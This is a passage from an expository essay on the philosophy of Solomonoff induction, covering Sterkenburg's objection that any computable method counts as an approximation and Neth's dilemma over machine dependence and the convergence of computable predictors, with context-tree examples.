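Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't universal. If GPT-4 doesn't propose anything close to the right rule, no scoring method can recover it. But the method does construct hypotheses to suit the data, which Solomonoff's theory never needs to do. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* suggests that good approximations may need to do this, to merge programs that make the same predictions, and to reuse parts of programs, the last of which context trees already do.

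### Does every method count as an approximation?

Sterkenburg objects that any computable method approximates $M$ on some machine, and a simple construction shows how. We can start with a poor prediction rule, such as "the next bit is the opposite of the last with probability 0.9", and build a machine around it. The machine follows this rule if its first input bit is 0, and imitates an ordinary universal machine if its input begins with ten thousand 1s. This new machine is universal, but if we limit code length to 5,000 bits, the poor rule is the only hypothesis left. Raising the limit past 10,000 bits brings in the other programs, and the approximation eventually approaches the new machine's $M$.

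The poor rule is therefore an early stage in approximating a universal mixture, and so is any method machine learning currently uses. Sterkenburg concludes that describing the field as moving toward Solomonoff's ideal is uninformative. As advice, the ideal seems to amount to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

One reply is to fix the machine, the weights and the limits before looking at a method, so that the claim that it approximates the mixture could turn out to be false. Zenil and colleagues chose a specific weight for a specific rule, and all 26 language models failed the test. At depth 5, a context tree mixture is guaranteed to come within 31 bits of its best tree, while the poor rule has no such guarantee.

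This reply justifies the word "approximation", but it doesn't show that the chosen machine is a good one. Sterkenburg suggests asking directly which assumptions a learning method makes and which data they suit. For untrained networks, the interesting question is then why real data are so often the kind that one particular compression algorithm compresses well. The link to a universal ideal doesn't explain this.

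Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much relevant data as possible as a remedy. The data would then determine the choice of reference machine, since learning from a dataset amounts to changing that machine. This works to the extent that future data resemble the training data, which is again an assumption about the world.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the standard replies to the two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction undermine each other. The first problem is that the mixture depends on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that this doesn't matter in the long run, because mixtures on different machines converge to each other. The second problem is that the mixture is uncomputable, and defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation. Neth objects that computable approximations need not converge.

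The argument has four steps:

1. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence.
2. A second computable predictor can give that same sequence a positive probability.
3. The usual convergence theorem requires the two predictors to agree about which events have probability zero, so it doesn't apply to them.
4. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the second predictor must then give some positive probability to the two moving toward maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

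For example, the first predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin toss, while the second gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin and weight 1/2 to "0s forever". The first always gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s, the second gives it probability 99.9%, and this rises with each further 0.

The predictions of two context-tree mixtures can also differ forever. On the repeated pattern 0000001, a mixture of depth 6 learns to predict every bit, while one of depth 5 keeps giving probabilities near 1/2 to two bits in every seven. People who agree on a reference machine may still approximate its mixture in different ways, so settling the choice of machine wouldn't rule out lasting differences in their predictions.

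If we accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, they must all rule out the same computable sequence in advance, because each approximation rules out at least one. Neth points out that this assumes something about the world beyond its computability, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that a forecaster could hold the uncomputable probabilities as their real beliefs and use the approximations only to calculate and report them. The lack of convergence would then affect the approximations but not the beliefs. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold such beliefs, but doubts that a physical person or machine can, since everything they do seems to follow from computable probabilities.

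The dilemma still allows a more limited kind of agreement. Two approximations that both learn the true source converge to each other on its data, as all context tree mixtures of depth 6 or more do on 0000001. People who share an assumption about the source can therefore still expect to agree eventually. *Subjective Bayesians*, who regard starting probabilities as personal assumptions, never expected more, and Neth sees no new difficulty for them.
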